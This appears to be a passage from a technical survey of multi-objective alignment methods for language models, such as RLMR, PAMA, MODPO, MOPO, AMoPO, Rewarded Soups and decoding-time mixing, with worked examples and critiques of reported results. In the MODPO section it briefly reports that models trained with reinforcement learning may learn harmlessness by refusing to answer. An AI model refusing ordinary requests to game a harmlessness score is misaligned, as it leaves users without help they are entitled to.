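A creative-writing model has to write well and follow instructions such as a word limit. A fixed penalty for breaking an instruction may be too small when the offending story is much better written than the others in its group. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the penalty separately for each group, so that every story that breaks an instruction gets a negative advantage.

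One model scores writing quality and another checks whether a story meets all its constraints. With $n$ stories, $k$ of which break a constraint, the penalty $\delta$ has to satisfy

$$\delta\ \ge\ \frac{n\,r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}+n\,m-\sum_i r_i}{n-k}$$

where $r_i$ is a story's quality score, $r_{\max}^{\text{vio}}$ is the highest score among the stories that break a constraint, and $m$ is how far below the new average those stories must end up.

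Suppose four stories score 9, 8, 6 and 5 for quality, and the one that scores 9 is too long. With $m=1$, the penalty is $(36+4-28)/3=4$. The scores become 5, 8, 6 and 5, with an average of 6, so the long story falls one point below the average. A fixed penalty of 2 would have lowered its score only to 7, above the new average of 6.5, and training would still have made such stories more probable.

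The rule gives constraints absolute priority, so it can reward bad writing. If three stories score 9, 8 and 7 but break a constraint, and the only compliant story scores 2, the penalty is 14 and the update favours the compliant story. Liao and colleagues accept this because they consider a partly compliant text as useless as one that fails completely. They also discard groups in which every story fails or all the scores are very high or very low.

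The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B. In WritingBench, a language model rates writing out of 10. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Training | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Writing quality only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Constraints only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Equal-weight average | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR without discarding groups | 7.34 | **87.1%** |
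| RLMR | **7.93** | 86.7% |

The penalty alone produced the whole gain in following instructions over the equal-weight average, but only about a quarter of the gain in writing quality. Most of the gain in writing quality appeared when the method also discarded uninformative groups. RLMR also beat the equal-weight average on both measures for three other models, ranging from 8 to 72 billion parameters. In a human evaluation on 200 prompts, raters preferred RLMR's text to the equal-weight version in 33.5% of comparisons, and the rest were ties or losses.

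The RLMR test uses prose, but one of its two goals has a yes-or-no answer. RLMR could enforce a requirement that ideas use public data, but it has no setting to weight novelty at 60% and feasibility at 40%.

### When rewards pull the model in opposite directions

Even well-scaled rewards can work against each other. Each reward has a gradient, the direction of change in the model's parameters that raises the reward fastest. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, which means that a small step along one lowers the reward for the other.

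Suppose a model has only two parameters, and the gradient is (1, 0) for novelty and (−2, 1) for feasibility. Adding them gives (−1, 1), so the update raises feasibility but lowers novelty despite the equal weights. An older method, the multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Here the weights are 0.7 for novelty and 0.3 for feasibility, which give a combined gradient of (0.1, 0.3) and raise both rewards at the same rate. If the shortest combination is zero, the model has reached a Pareto stationary point, where no small step improves every reward.

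For a language model, MGDA would need to compare gradients with billions of entries. He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid this with a method called PAMA. It replaces the gradients with advantages, which are single numbers, and sets negative advantages to zero. It then chooses weights $c_i$ that are non-negative and sum to 1 to solve

$$\min_{c}\Big(\sum_i c_i A_i\Big)^2$$

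The solution has a closed form. If all the advantages are positive, the smallest one gets all the weight, and if any is zero or negative, the combined advantage is zero. For example, advantages of 0.8 for novelty and 0.3 for feasibility give 0.3. If feasibility were −0.2, the result would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that answer. In effect, PAMA applies the minimum rule from the section on combining scores, but to advantages, so the model learns only from answers that do better than expected on every reward.

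He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point under assumptions about smoothness and step size. The proof applies to the objective without negative advantages, so it may still be possible to improve both original rewards at that point. The proof also doesn't determine which trade-off the model will reach. PAMA calculates the weights itself, so a developer can't use them to emphasise novelty.

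In the smallest test, the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 learned to write long, positive film reviews. PAMA had the highest average reward for both sentiment and length. Its sentiment reward was 2.32, compared with 1.62 for a weighted sum and 1.47 for a version of MGDA. Its length reward was 1.42, compared with 1.23 for the weighted sum and 1.19 for the MGDA version.

The largest test, which used LLaMA-2 7B and rewarded harmless and long answers, was less favourable to PAMA. It had the best harmlessness reward (0.44, against −0.13 for the weighted sum and −0.28 for MGDA) but the worst length reward (3.14, against 5.35 and 9.08). He and Maghsudi say that PAMA optimised both goals, but these figures, which come from a single run, show a different trade-off rather than an improvement on both.

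Ignoring answers on which the rewards disagree may also discard useful information. Wang and colleagues tested GD²PO, which masks conflicting advantages. It averaged 39.5% on the mathematics benchmarks, about 3 points below GDPO, and its answers were nearly the same length.

### Setting minimum levels instead of weights

Sometimes a developer knows what level of a facet is acceptable but not what weight would produce it. They might want the most novel ideas possible with an average feasibility of at least 0.6. A Lagrange multiplier, written $\lambda$, turns this requirement into a weight that changes during training. The policy trains on $r_{\text{nov}}+\lambda\,r_{\text{feas}}$, and after each round the program updates

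$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(0.6-\bar r_{\text{feas}})\big)$$

where $\bar r_{\text{feas}}$ is the current average feasibility and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\eta=0.5$, an average of 0.5 raises the weight to 0.55 and an average of 0.7 lowers it to 0.45. Like SA-MRPO, this reduces the weight on a facet that is doing well, but the developer decides what counts as well enough.

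Safe RLHF (Dai and colleagues, 2024) brought this idea to language models. According to Song and colleagues, it treats helpfulness and harmlessness as a constrained optimisation problem, with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Liu and colleagues cite it as an early example of adjusting the balance between two goals during training. No experiment in this section compares GDPO or its alternatives with a Lagrangian method, so it is hard to say which would work better.

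A minimum level requires a score with meaningful units, and the policy must be able to reach that level. If the policy can't score above 0.5, $\lambda$ keeps growing until novelty has little influence. The constraint applies to the average score, so individual ideas can still fall below the minimum. The next section covers thresholds for training on preference pairs.

Song and colleagues use a stricter rule because an average is not enough for safety. If a separate judge finds that a dialogue endangers the patient, its advantage becomes a fixed negative number, whatever its other scores. They say this always ranks unsafe dialogues below safe ones. That holds only if the number is below −5, because a safe dialogue's advantage is the sum of five other signals, each between −1 and 1. They report that their full method beat the baselines they tested, including GRPO and GDPO. Their method differs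 from GDPO in several ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show how much the safety rule contributed.

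## Learning several goals directly from preference pairs

DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, so it avoids the repeated sampling and scoring that the methods in the previous section require. But a labeller who picks the better answer in a pair has already weighed the goals against each other, as discussed in the first section.

Suppose someone asks how to stop taking sleeping pills. Answer A gives a week-by-week schedule for cutting the dose. Answer B explains why stopping suddenly is dangerous and suggests asking the prescribing doctor for a schedule. The table gives invented rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale and the weighted totals for three weights on helpfulness, with the remainder on safety.

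| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Total, weight 0.5 | Total, weight 0.6 | Total, weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.40 | **1.55** |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | **1.50** | 1.40 | 1.30 |

The label flips at a weight of 0.6, so two labellers whose weights fall on either side of it could agree on how helpful and how safe each answer is and still pick different winners. In a single set of labels, their disagreement would look like noise. A developer who wants to choose the balance therefore needs separate information about each facet and has to decide how to handle pairs on which the facets conflict.

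### Dropping or mixing the conflicting labels

The simplest approach is to keep only the pairs in which one answer wins on every facet. This discards the comparisons that matter most, those between two answers on the Pareto front. Each of those answers is better on some facet, so the labels conflict.

In *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025) tested this on a toy problem where an answer is a number between 0 and 1. One reward is highest at 0.25 and the other at 0, so every number from 0 to 0.25 is on the front. The two rewards rank any two numbers in that range in opposite orders. Apart from label noise, the filtered data therefore contained no comparisons between points on the front, and DPO missed large parts of it. DPO also missed large parts when the labels came from a single reward or from one weighted sum of the two.

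Another option is to keep both sets of labels and minimise a weighted average of their DPO losses. This averages the probabilities of winning, which stay between 0 and 1, so a very large reward gap counts for too little. If A's safety reward were 6 points below B's, the weighted sum of rewards would favour A only once helpfulness had a weight above 0.86, whereas the averaged loss would favour A from about 0.68.

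### How MODPO turns the other facets into a margin

*Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Multi-Objective Direct Preference Optimization (MODPO), which extends DPO to weighted sums of rewards. MODPO trains the language model on preference pairs for one goal and uses reward models for the others.

The derivation begins as DPO's does. Under a KL penalty, the best policy for the weighted sum satisfies

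$$\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. Solving for the reward on facet $k$ gives

$$r_k(x,y)=\frac{1}{w_k}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\sum_{i\ne k}w_i r_i(x,y)+c(x)\right]$$

The Bradley–Terry model says that the labels for facet $k$ depend on the gap in $r_k$ between the two answers. In that gap $c(x)$ cancels, which leaves the loss

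$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta\Delta-m}{w_k}\right)\right]$$

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)},\qquad m=\sum_{i\neq k}w_i\big(r_i(x,y_w)-r_i(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\beta\Delta$ is the total gap between winner and loser that the policy currently implies. The margin $m$ is the part of that gap due to the other facets, so $\beta\Delta-m$ is the part due to facet $k$. Because facet $k$ enters the total with weight $w_k$, dividing this part by $w_k$ puts it back on the scale of the labels. When $w_k=1$, the margin vanishes and the loss is ordinary DPO.

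The weights appear in both the margin and the division, so each choice of weights needs its own training run, although the reward models can be reused. With weights spaced 0.2 apart, covering two facets takes 6 runs, three takes 21, and four takes 56.

### The loss for one pair

For the two answers about sleeping pills, suppose the labels are for helpfulness and a reward model supplies the safety scores. A labeller marks A as more helpful. With equal weights, the margin is $0.5\times(0.5-2.0)=-0.75$. At the start of training the policy equals the reference, so $\Delta=0$ and the loss is

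$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{0+0.75}{0.5}\right)=-\log\sigma(1.5)\approx0.20$$

DPO's loss would be 0.69. MODPO's is lower because it already predicts that A is more helpful. The starting model scores the two answers equally overall and A is less safe, so A must be more helpful to make up the difference.

The update from this label still makes A more probable, even though B has the higher total. The direction reverses because other labellers, or labels on similar pairs, sometimes favour B, and a label for B pushes about 4.5 times as hard as a label for A. With a helpfulness gap of 1, about 73% of labels favour A and 27% favour B, so the combined push toward B is stronger. Most data sets label each pair only once, so MODPO relies on the model generalising across many pairs.

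The table shows where training would settle with $\beta=0.5$.

| Weight on helpfulness | Margin | Starting loss if A wins | Change in A's odds against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.20 | 0.002 | × 0.14 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | 0.20 | × 0.61 |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 0.52 | × 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.69 | × 7.4 |

At a weight of 0.2, labels for A have almost no effect and the rare labels for B have a very large one, which could make training noisy. It seems sensible to use the pairs for whichever facet has the larger weight, though Zhou and colleagues got similar results when they swapped the roles of helpfulness and harmlessness in their tests.

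MODPO is designed to reach the same optimum as reinforcement learning on a weighted sum, so it shares the weakness with balanced answers that was described in the section on combining scores. Its derivation allows the margin to come from any function of the prompt and answer, such as a steep penalty for low safety, but the facet with the preference pairs must still enter as a simple weighted term.

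### MODPO and reinforcement learning in 2023

For their safety test, Zhou and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model on 10,000 examples with separate helpfulness and harmlessness labels, using six weightings of the two goals. When existing reward models supplied both the labels and the final scores, MODPO's trade-offs were at least as good as those from reinforcement learning. MODPO generally scored higher on helpfulness and slightly lower on harmlessness, perhaps because models trained with reinforcement learning easily learn to be harmless by refusing to answer. MODPO also outperformed the weighted average of DPO losses.

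MODPO did better than reinforcement learning at writing long answers to questions about Wikipedia passages, for all three pairs of goals tested. The evaluation is weaker here because the scores came from the same reward models used in training.

Training one model with MODPO took 4.0 GPU hours on the safety task and 9.4 on question answering, compared with 13.8 and 34.0 with reinforcement learning. This difference mattered in 2023, but it is little help in choosing between the methods today, because the reinforcement-learning baseline had to train a network to predict expected reward, which GRPO doesn't need, and both base models are now very old.

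### MOPO replaces weights with minimum levels

Agnihotri and colleagues posted Multi-Objective Preference Optimization (MOPO) in May 2025 and presented it at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Like the Lagrangian methods in the previous section, MOPO improves performance on one goal while keeping the others above a minimum. It learns from preference pairs that each have a label for every goal, and it needs no reward model.

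Let $p(y\succ y')$ be the probability that answer $y$ beats answer $y'$ on the main goal, and $q_j(y\succ y')$ the same for secondary goal $j$. MOPO solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\succ y')\big]-\tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[q_j(y\succ y')\big]\ge b_j$$

where $y$ comes from the policy, $y'$ comes from the model that wrote the data, and $\tau$ is the strength of the KL penalty. A minimum of $b_j=0.6$ for safety means that the policy's answers should beat the data's answers on safety 60% of the time on average. That is easier to interpret than a minimum on a raw reward score.

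With a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda_j$ for each secondary goal, the best policy satisfies

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\;\propto\;\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'}\Big[p(y\succ y')+\sum_j\lambda_j\,q_j(y\succ y')\Big]\right)$$

Suppose a policy can give only answer A or answer B, and starts out equally likely to give either. Against the answers in the data, A wins 80% of the time on helpfulness and 35% on safety, while B wins 60% on helpfulness and 75% on safety. With $\tau=0.1$ and no minimum safety win rate, the policy gives A 88% of the time and wins only 40% of safety comparisons. Requiring a safety win rate of 60% raises $\lambda$ to about 0.63, but the policy still gives A, the less safe answer, 37.5% of the time because the minimum applies only to the average.

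The formula above is a weighted sum of win probabilities with weights 1 and $\lambda_j$, although the paper presents MOPO as an alternative to weighted sums. Each set of levels still needs its own run.

A full training step works as follows:

1. The program estimates each secondary goal pessimistically, by giving more weight to the answers on which the policy does badly. This allows for errors from having limited data.
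2. It raises or lowers the multipliers according to these estimates.
3. It computes the ratio $\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the answers in the batch.
4. It trains the policy to imitate those answers, weighting each one by its ratio.

At regular intervals, an earlier version of the policy becomes the new reference, and the minimums also change because the right values are usually unknown in advance. Each new minimum is a fixed fraction of the level an earlier policy reached. If the fraction is 0.9 and safety falls to its minimum every time, a level of 0.60 drops to 0.54, then 0.49, then 0.44. A developer who needs a firm minimum should therefore keep it fixed.

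### Results for MOPO

Agnihotri and colleagues first tried MOPO on three possible answers with known preferences. When one answer beat the others on both goals, MOPO learned to choose it. When two answers were each better on one goal and the third was worse than both, MOPO gave the two good answers equal probability. This correctly solves the problem as they set it up, but each of those answers favors one goal, so the results are balanced only on average. On the earlier toy problem, MOPO came close to the known front.

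The language-model tests used phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, and four models with 7 or 8 billion. Reward models scored the answers on two goals at a time. The table shows normalised scores for phi-1.5, averaged over five runs, with the main goal first. The PARM method accepts requested weights when the model is in use.

| Method | Helpful, harmless | Humorous, harmless | Free of hallucination, faithful | Preferred, faithful |
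|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on agreeing pairs | 0.22, 0.19 | 0.27, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.35 | 0.31, 0.34 |
| MODPO | 0.21, 0.20 | 0.25, 0.24 | 0.34, 0.35 | 0.31, 0.30 |
| PARM | 0.28, 0.24 | 0.33, 0.32 | 0.39, **0.41** | **0.47**, **0.49** |
| MOPO | **0.29**, **0.26** | **0.37**, **0.36** | **0.42**, 0.39 | **0.47**, 0.45 |

MOPO beat MODPO and DPO on agreeing pairs everywhere in this table. Its differences from PARM are mostly no larger than the variation between runs, and PARM did better on the last pair of goals. PARM also beat MOPO on helpfulness and matched it on harmlessness with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

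With three goals and the 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model, MOPO scored 0.39 for helpfulness, 0.22 for humour and 0.17 for harmlessness. PARM scored 0.31, 0.17 and 0.23. Both methods have a lowest score of 0.17, and PARM's scores are closer together, so these results don't support the paper's claim that MOPO reached the most balanced trade-off. The abstract's claim that MOPO "Pareto-dominate[s] baselines" doesn't hold here either, since PARM was better on harmlessness.

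### AMoPO removes the reward and reference models

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, simplify training further. Their method, Adaptive Multi-objective Preference Optimization, builds on SimPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the comparison with a reference model by the answer's average log-probability per token. For each facet $k$, AMoPO rewrites the prompt as $x_k$, which tells the model to focus on that facet and states a score for it. The loss is

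$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{AMoPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k\alpha_k\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w\mid x_k)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l\mid x_k)\right)\right]$$

where $|y|$ is the length of an answer in tokens and the weights $\alpha_k$ sum to 1. Without a reference model, training needs less memory, but the loss has no KL penalty.

The same answer $y_w$ is the winner for every facet. If A wins overall despite being less safe than B, the loss makes A more probable than B even when the prompt specifies a focus on safety. The safety score in the prompt may indicate that A is weak on safety, but the choice of winner still implicitly weights the facets.

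AMoPO's adaptive weights don't solve this. For each facet, the program calculates the mean and variance of the model's token probabilities and draws a number from the matching normal distribution. It then converts these draws into weights with a softmax. If the mean probabilities for three facets are 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70, using the means directly would give weights of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. With a standard deviation of 0.3, a typical draw might give 0.23, 0.43 and 0.34. So the weights are nearly equal on average but vary a lot at random, and they tend to be slightly higher for facets on which the model is already confident. A developer could substitute chosen weights, but with one winner for all the facets, those weights would change only which prompts count most.

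The experiments trained models for helpfulness, correctness and instruction following on HelpSteer2, a data set with ratings for several attributes. The table shows win rates for Qwen2.5 models against a reference answer, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, 7B | Arena-Hard, 7B | AlpacaEval 2, 14B | Arena-Hard, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 41.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% | 66.8% |
| SimPO | 56.1% | 64.2% | 58.6% | 67.8% |
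| MODPO | 52.8% | 63.4% | 55.7% | 68.8% |
| AMoPO | **58.5%** | **64.4%** | **63.9%** | **73.4%** |

Liu and colleagues report that AMoPO improved on the baselines by an average of 28.5%. Most of that comes from one very weak baseline, ORPO, and the average without it is about 9.5%. SimPO is the most informative comparison because it is similar to AMoPO but has only one objective. AMoPO improved on it by 2.1% at 7 billion parameters and 6.1% at 14 billion.

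Random weights did about as well as fixed equal weights for the two smaller Qwen models. They did better by about 4 points on each benchmark for Qwen2.5-32B, and by 8 and 13 points for Llama-3.1-8B. The paper attributes the gain for Qwen2.5-32B to the model's greater ability and the gain for Llama to its weaker starting point, so it's hard to predict which other models would benefit.

During training, the gaps between preferred and rejected answers grew together on all three facets. The paper treats this as a sign that the facets reinforce each other, but the loss would tend to produce this pattern anyway because it favours the same answer on each facet. The paper also reports slightly better scores than MODPO for harmlessness and brevity. These scores are useful for checking side effects, but they don't test whether a user can trade one goal against another.

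### What the three methods need

| | MODPO | MOPO | AMoPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Preference pairs for one facet | A winner on every facet for each pair | One overall winner, and scores on every facet |
| Reward models | One for every other facet | None | None |
| Reference model | Yes | Yes | No |
| What the developer chooses | Weights | Minimum levels | Nothing, by default |
| Runs | One for each set of weights | One for each set of levels | One |

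No paper here compares all three methods, and MODPO's results vary a lot between papers. MODPO was close to SimPO in AMoPO's tests, but in MOPO's test with three goals it scored lower than DPO on agreeing pairs for every goal. For a developer who wants a particular balance, MODPO has the clearest link between the chosen weights and the result. MOPO suits someone who can state an acceptable level more easily than a weight. AMoPO is better described as a way to improve general quality.

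### Where fixed pairs fall short

Labels that agree too often, unlike labels that conflict, give too much weight to the quality they share. If a developer weights helpfulness, correctness and novelty equally, and the same response almost always wins on the first two, the quality those two share gets about two-thirds of the weight. Zhou and colleagues found a case of this in question answering, where copying passages from the source improves both factuality and completeness. Models trained with most of the weight on either goal sometimes copied passages. When testing three goals, they replaced completeness with overall preference.

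If no pairs have been labelled for the facets that matter, MODPO can still train on randomly labelled pairs, with reward models supplying all the useful information through the margin. MOPO can't do this because it needs labels for each facet. Even with MODPO, a perfect novelty reward model won't help much if both ideas in every pair are equally ordinary, since the margin is then close to zero. In one of MOPO's three-answer tests, one answer never appeared in the pairs, and the policy gave it less and less probability as the KL penalty weakened. That is cautious behaviour for safety, but for novelty the unseen answer could be the one the developer wants.

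Finally, the pairs become less relevant as the policy moves away from the model that generated them. MOPO updates its reference model and reweights the old answers by how much more probable they have become, but it collects no new ones. If each token of a 200-token answer becomes 2% more probable, the whole answer becomes about 52 times as probable, so a few answers can dominate the update. In his doctoral thesis, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, Agnihotri (2025) concludes from a comparison with DPO that learning from the policy's own new answers works best when the ideal policy is far from the reference. That comparison used a simple decision problem rather than a language model with several goals, so it supports the general concern but doesn't show how much worse the results would be here. The direct remedy is to generate and label new pairs during training, as one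 of the methods in the next section does, though this brings back much of the work that DPO was attractive for avoiding.

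## One model that can be set to different balances

MODPO needs a separate training run for every set of weights. Other methods avoid this by writing the setting into the prompt during training, using reinforcement learning across many settings, averaging the parameters of models trained on single rewards, or combining next-token probabilities during generation. LDC's activation controllers, described earlier, are another option.

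### Scores or weights in the prompt

Yang, Pan and colleagues introduced Rewards-in-Context (RiC), a method that relies on supervised training, in 2024. A program scores each training answer on every facet and puts the scores before the prompt. For example, if an idea scored 0.8 for novelty and 0.4 for feasibility, those two numbers appear before its prompt. The model learns which kinds of answer go with which scores. It then generates more answers and is also trained on the high-scoring ones.

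Users think in weights, so RiC needs a function that converts weights into target scores. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) points out that this requires the developer to know the range of each reward. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also objects that RiC has no step that directly improves the policy. A user can request 0.95 on both facets, but if no training answer scored close to that, the model has no example to follow.

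*ParetoHqD* (2025), a successor to RiC, represents the user's balance as a direction in the space of scores. For example, target scores of 0.8 and 0.4 become a ratio of 2 to 1, which avoids setting a target the model can't reach. Fine-tuning runs in two stages, each on answers near the Pareto front and close to that direction. This removes mediocre answers from the training data, but each direction needs its own data and fine-tuning, so ParetoHqD is somewhat less flexible than RiC.

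MO-ODPO puts the weights themselves in the prompt and trains on new preference pairs. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, describe a training step as follows:

1. The program draws a set of weights, such as 0.7 for novelty and 0.3 for feasibility, and writes them in front of the prompt.
2. The policy writes two answers.
3. Reward models score both answers on every facet without seeing the weights.
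4. The answer with the higher weighted total becomes the winner, and the policy takes an ordinary DPO step.

As with the two answers about sleeping pills, changing the weights can change which answer wins, so the same pair can train the policy to favour either answer, depending on the setting in the prompt. MO-ODPO also avoids the stale pairs that limit MODPO and MOPO, because the policy writes new answers throughout training.

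### Reinforcement learning over many settings

Instead of choosing a winner, the next two methods train the policy on the rewards directly, using PPO. Multi-Objective Control (MOC), which He and colleagues published in April 2026, puts numerical weights in the prompt and trains on eleven settings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0). Its objective combines the weighted reward with a penalty for missing the requested balance:

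$$c_1\sum_k w_k J_k-c_2\max\!\left(0,\ \frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}(\bar r_k-w_k)^2-\phi\right)$$

Here $J_k$ is the PPO objective for facet $k$, $\bar r_k$ is its average rescaled reward, $n$ is the number of facets and $\phi=0.1$ is the tolerance. MOC recalculates $c_1$ and $c_2$ during training by applying MGDA's minimum-norm rule to advantages instead of gradients, much as PAMA does.

The penalty can push a score down. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, average scores of 0.8 for novelty and 0.7 for feasibility exceed the tolerance by 0.025. The penalty then lowers feasibility, even if the extra feasibility did not reduce novelty. This effect is stranger under MOC's rescaling, which sets the running average of each reward to 1. A target of 0.5 is therefore one standard deviation below average, and only the weighted reward pushes the policy toward good answers.

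MAESTRO, which Lee and colleagues published in October 2026, writes the weights as an instruction, such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each goal. It addresses how to choose which weights to use in training. MO-ODPO draws them from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over sets of weights that sum to 1. Setting its concentration parameter to 1 makes all settings equally likely, while lower values favour the extremes and higher values favour equal weights. Lee and colleagues found that a concentration of 5 was the best of three fixed values for balancing harmlessness with helpfulness, but the worst for balancing humour with helpfulness.

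MAESTRO therefore changes the distribution during training. In each round,

1. the policy answers eight prompts at random settings;
2. the program shifts the distribution toward the settings with low weighted scores;
3. the policy answers 64 more prompts at settings from the new distribution, and PPO trains it on the weighted rewards.

For the second step, the program replaces each score with a smoothed rank within the batch, so that a reward with a larger numerical range doesn't dominate.

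Training on a fixed distribution of settings can neglect rare ones. If a change to the policy raises the score by 0.1 on 90% of settings and lowers it by 0.1 on the rest, the average rises by 0.08. Ordinary training therefore favours the change, but a rule based on the worst setting may reject it. However, a low score doesn't show that a setting needs more training. If the only possible ideas score (0.95, 0.15) and (0.10, 0.95) on two goals, the best weighted total is 0.95 at either extreme and about 0.54 near equal weights, so the middle settings would score lowest even with a perfect policy.

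### Averaging the parameters of several models

Rewarded Soups, from Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), trains one model for each reward, starting from the same initial model. For a requested balance, it averages the models' parameters:

$$\theta(w)=\sum_i w_i\theta_i$$

If a parameter is 0.10 in the novelty model and 0.30 in the feasibility model, a novelty weight of 0.7 gives the merged model a value of 0.16. A new setting needs no training, but the developer has to store a set of parameters for every facet. Gupta and colleagues add that merging the parameters again for each user's request takes a lot of computation as the number of facets or settings grows.

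Averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a bad one. For example, suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by $a$ and then by $b$. Both (2, 2) and (−2, −2) multiply the input by 4, but their average, (0, 0), always outputs zero. Rewarded Soups depends on linear mode connectivity, meaning that performance doesn't drop sharply anywhere on the straight line between the models' parameters. A shared starting model makes this much more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and the models must have the same architecture.

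Even if the averaged model works, it hasn't been trained for the balance in question. Bone Soups, a later version of the method, starts from models trained on mixed rewards, such as 70% of one and 30% of the other, and adjusts the averaging to match. Lee and colleagues found it sensitive to that mixture. The front collapsed at 60%, the value the Bone Soups paper recommends.

### Combining probabilities while the model writes

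Multi-Objective Decoding (MOD), from Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), also starts from one model per reward, but it combines their predictions. The justification comes from the KL-penalised objective in the first section. The best policy for reward $i$ alone is

$$\pi_i(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_i(x,y)/\beta}}{Z_i(x)}$$

where $Z_i(x)$ rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Raising each policy to the power of its weight and multiplying gives

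$$\prod_i\pi_i(y\mid x)^{w_i}=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\sum_i w_i}\;\frac{e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)/\beta}}{\prod_i Z_i(x)^{w_i}}$$

The weights sum to 1, so the starting policy appears once. The denominator depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled. This leaves the starting probability times the exponential of the weighted reward divided by $\beta$, which is exactly the best policy for the weighted reward. The result holds if each single-goal policy is optimal and all share the same starting model and $\beta$.

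A program can't compute this product for every possible answer, so MOD applies it to each next token:

$$p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\ \propto\ \prod_i\pi_i(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})^{w_i}$$

This is an approximation because it rescales the probabilities after every token instead of once for the whole answer. Suppose an idea consists of an opening and an ending. The novelty and feasibility policies both give each of two openings a probability of 0.5. The table shows the probabilities of the endings.

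| Opening | Ending | Novelty policy | Feasibility policy | Product at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| A | second | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| B | first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The products sum to 0.6 after opening A and to 1 after opening B. The exact method weights the openings by these sums, so it gives A a probability of 0.6/1.6, or 37.5%. The token-by-token method chooses an opening without information about the endings, so it gives A 50% and starts too many ideas that force a choice between the two goals. The two methods agree only when the policies are equally compatible after every opening.

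MATO, which Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, introduced in May 2026, needs no specialised models. It gives one language model a separate instruction for each goal and treats the resulting probabilities as stand-ins for the single-goal policies. For each token, it compares the probability with and without the instruction. The logarithm of the ratio, multiplied by a constant, is a rough reward for that goal. MATO adds up these rewards over the text so far, then shifts weight toward neglected goals:

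$$w_k^{*}=\frac{w_k\,e^{-R_k/\tau}}{\sum_j w_j\,e^{-R_j/\tau}}$$

Here $R_k$ is the accumulated reward for goal $k$, and $\tau$ sets how closely the new weights follow the user's. If a user gives novelty a weight of 0.8 but its accumulated reward is 2 points higher than feasibility's, $\tau=1$ reduces the weight to 0.35. MATO then raises each single-goal probability to the power of its new weight and multiplies the results by the probabilities from a prompt that lists all the goals. Finally, it adjusts the result in 80 small steps that favour tokens the instructions have made more probable.

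The derivation for MOD doesn't apply to MATO, because an instruction doesn't turn a model into the optimal policy for a reward. Luo and colleagues report that their rough rewards rise with a judge's ratings. This supports using those rewards but doesn't show that MATO finds the best trade-off.

### Measuring a front and the effect of a setting

Evaluators test these methods by running the same prompts at many settings and plotting the average facet scores for each setting. Hypervolume summarises the plot in one number. With two facets, it is the area that the model's points dominate, measured from a reference point that marks poor performance on both.

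Suppose model P's answers change when the user changes the settings, and model Q's don't. The table shows the average novelty and feasibility of each model's answers.

| Weight on novelty | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (0.3, 0.8) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| 0.5 | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.7, 0.7) |
| 0.8 | (0.8, 0.3) | (0.7, 0.7) |

Each point dominates the rectangle between itself and the reference point, and the hypervolume counts overlapping areas only once. With the reference point at (0, 0), the hypervolumes are

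$$\mathrm{HV}_P=0.3\times0.8+0.3\times0.6+0.2\times0.3=0.48,\qquad \mathrm{HV}_Q=0.7\times0.7=0.49$$

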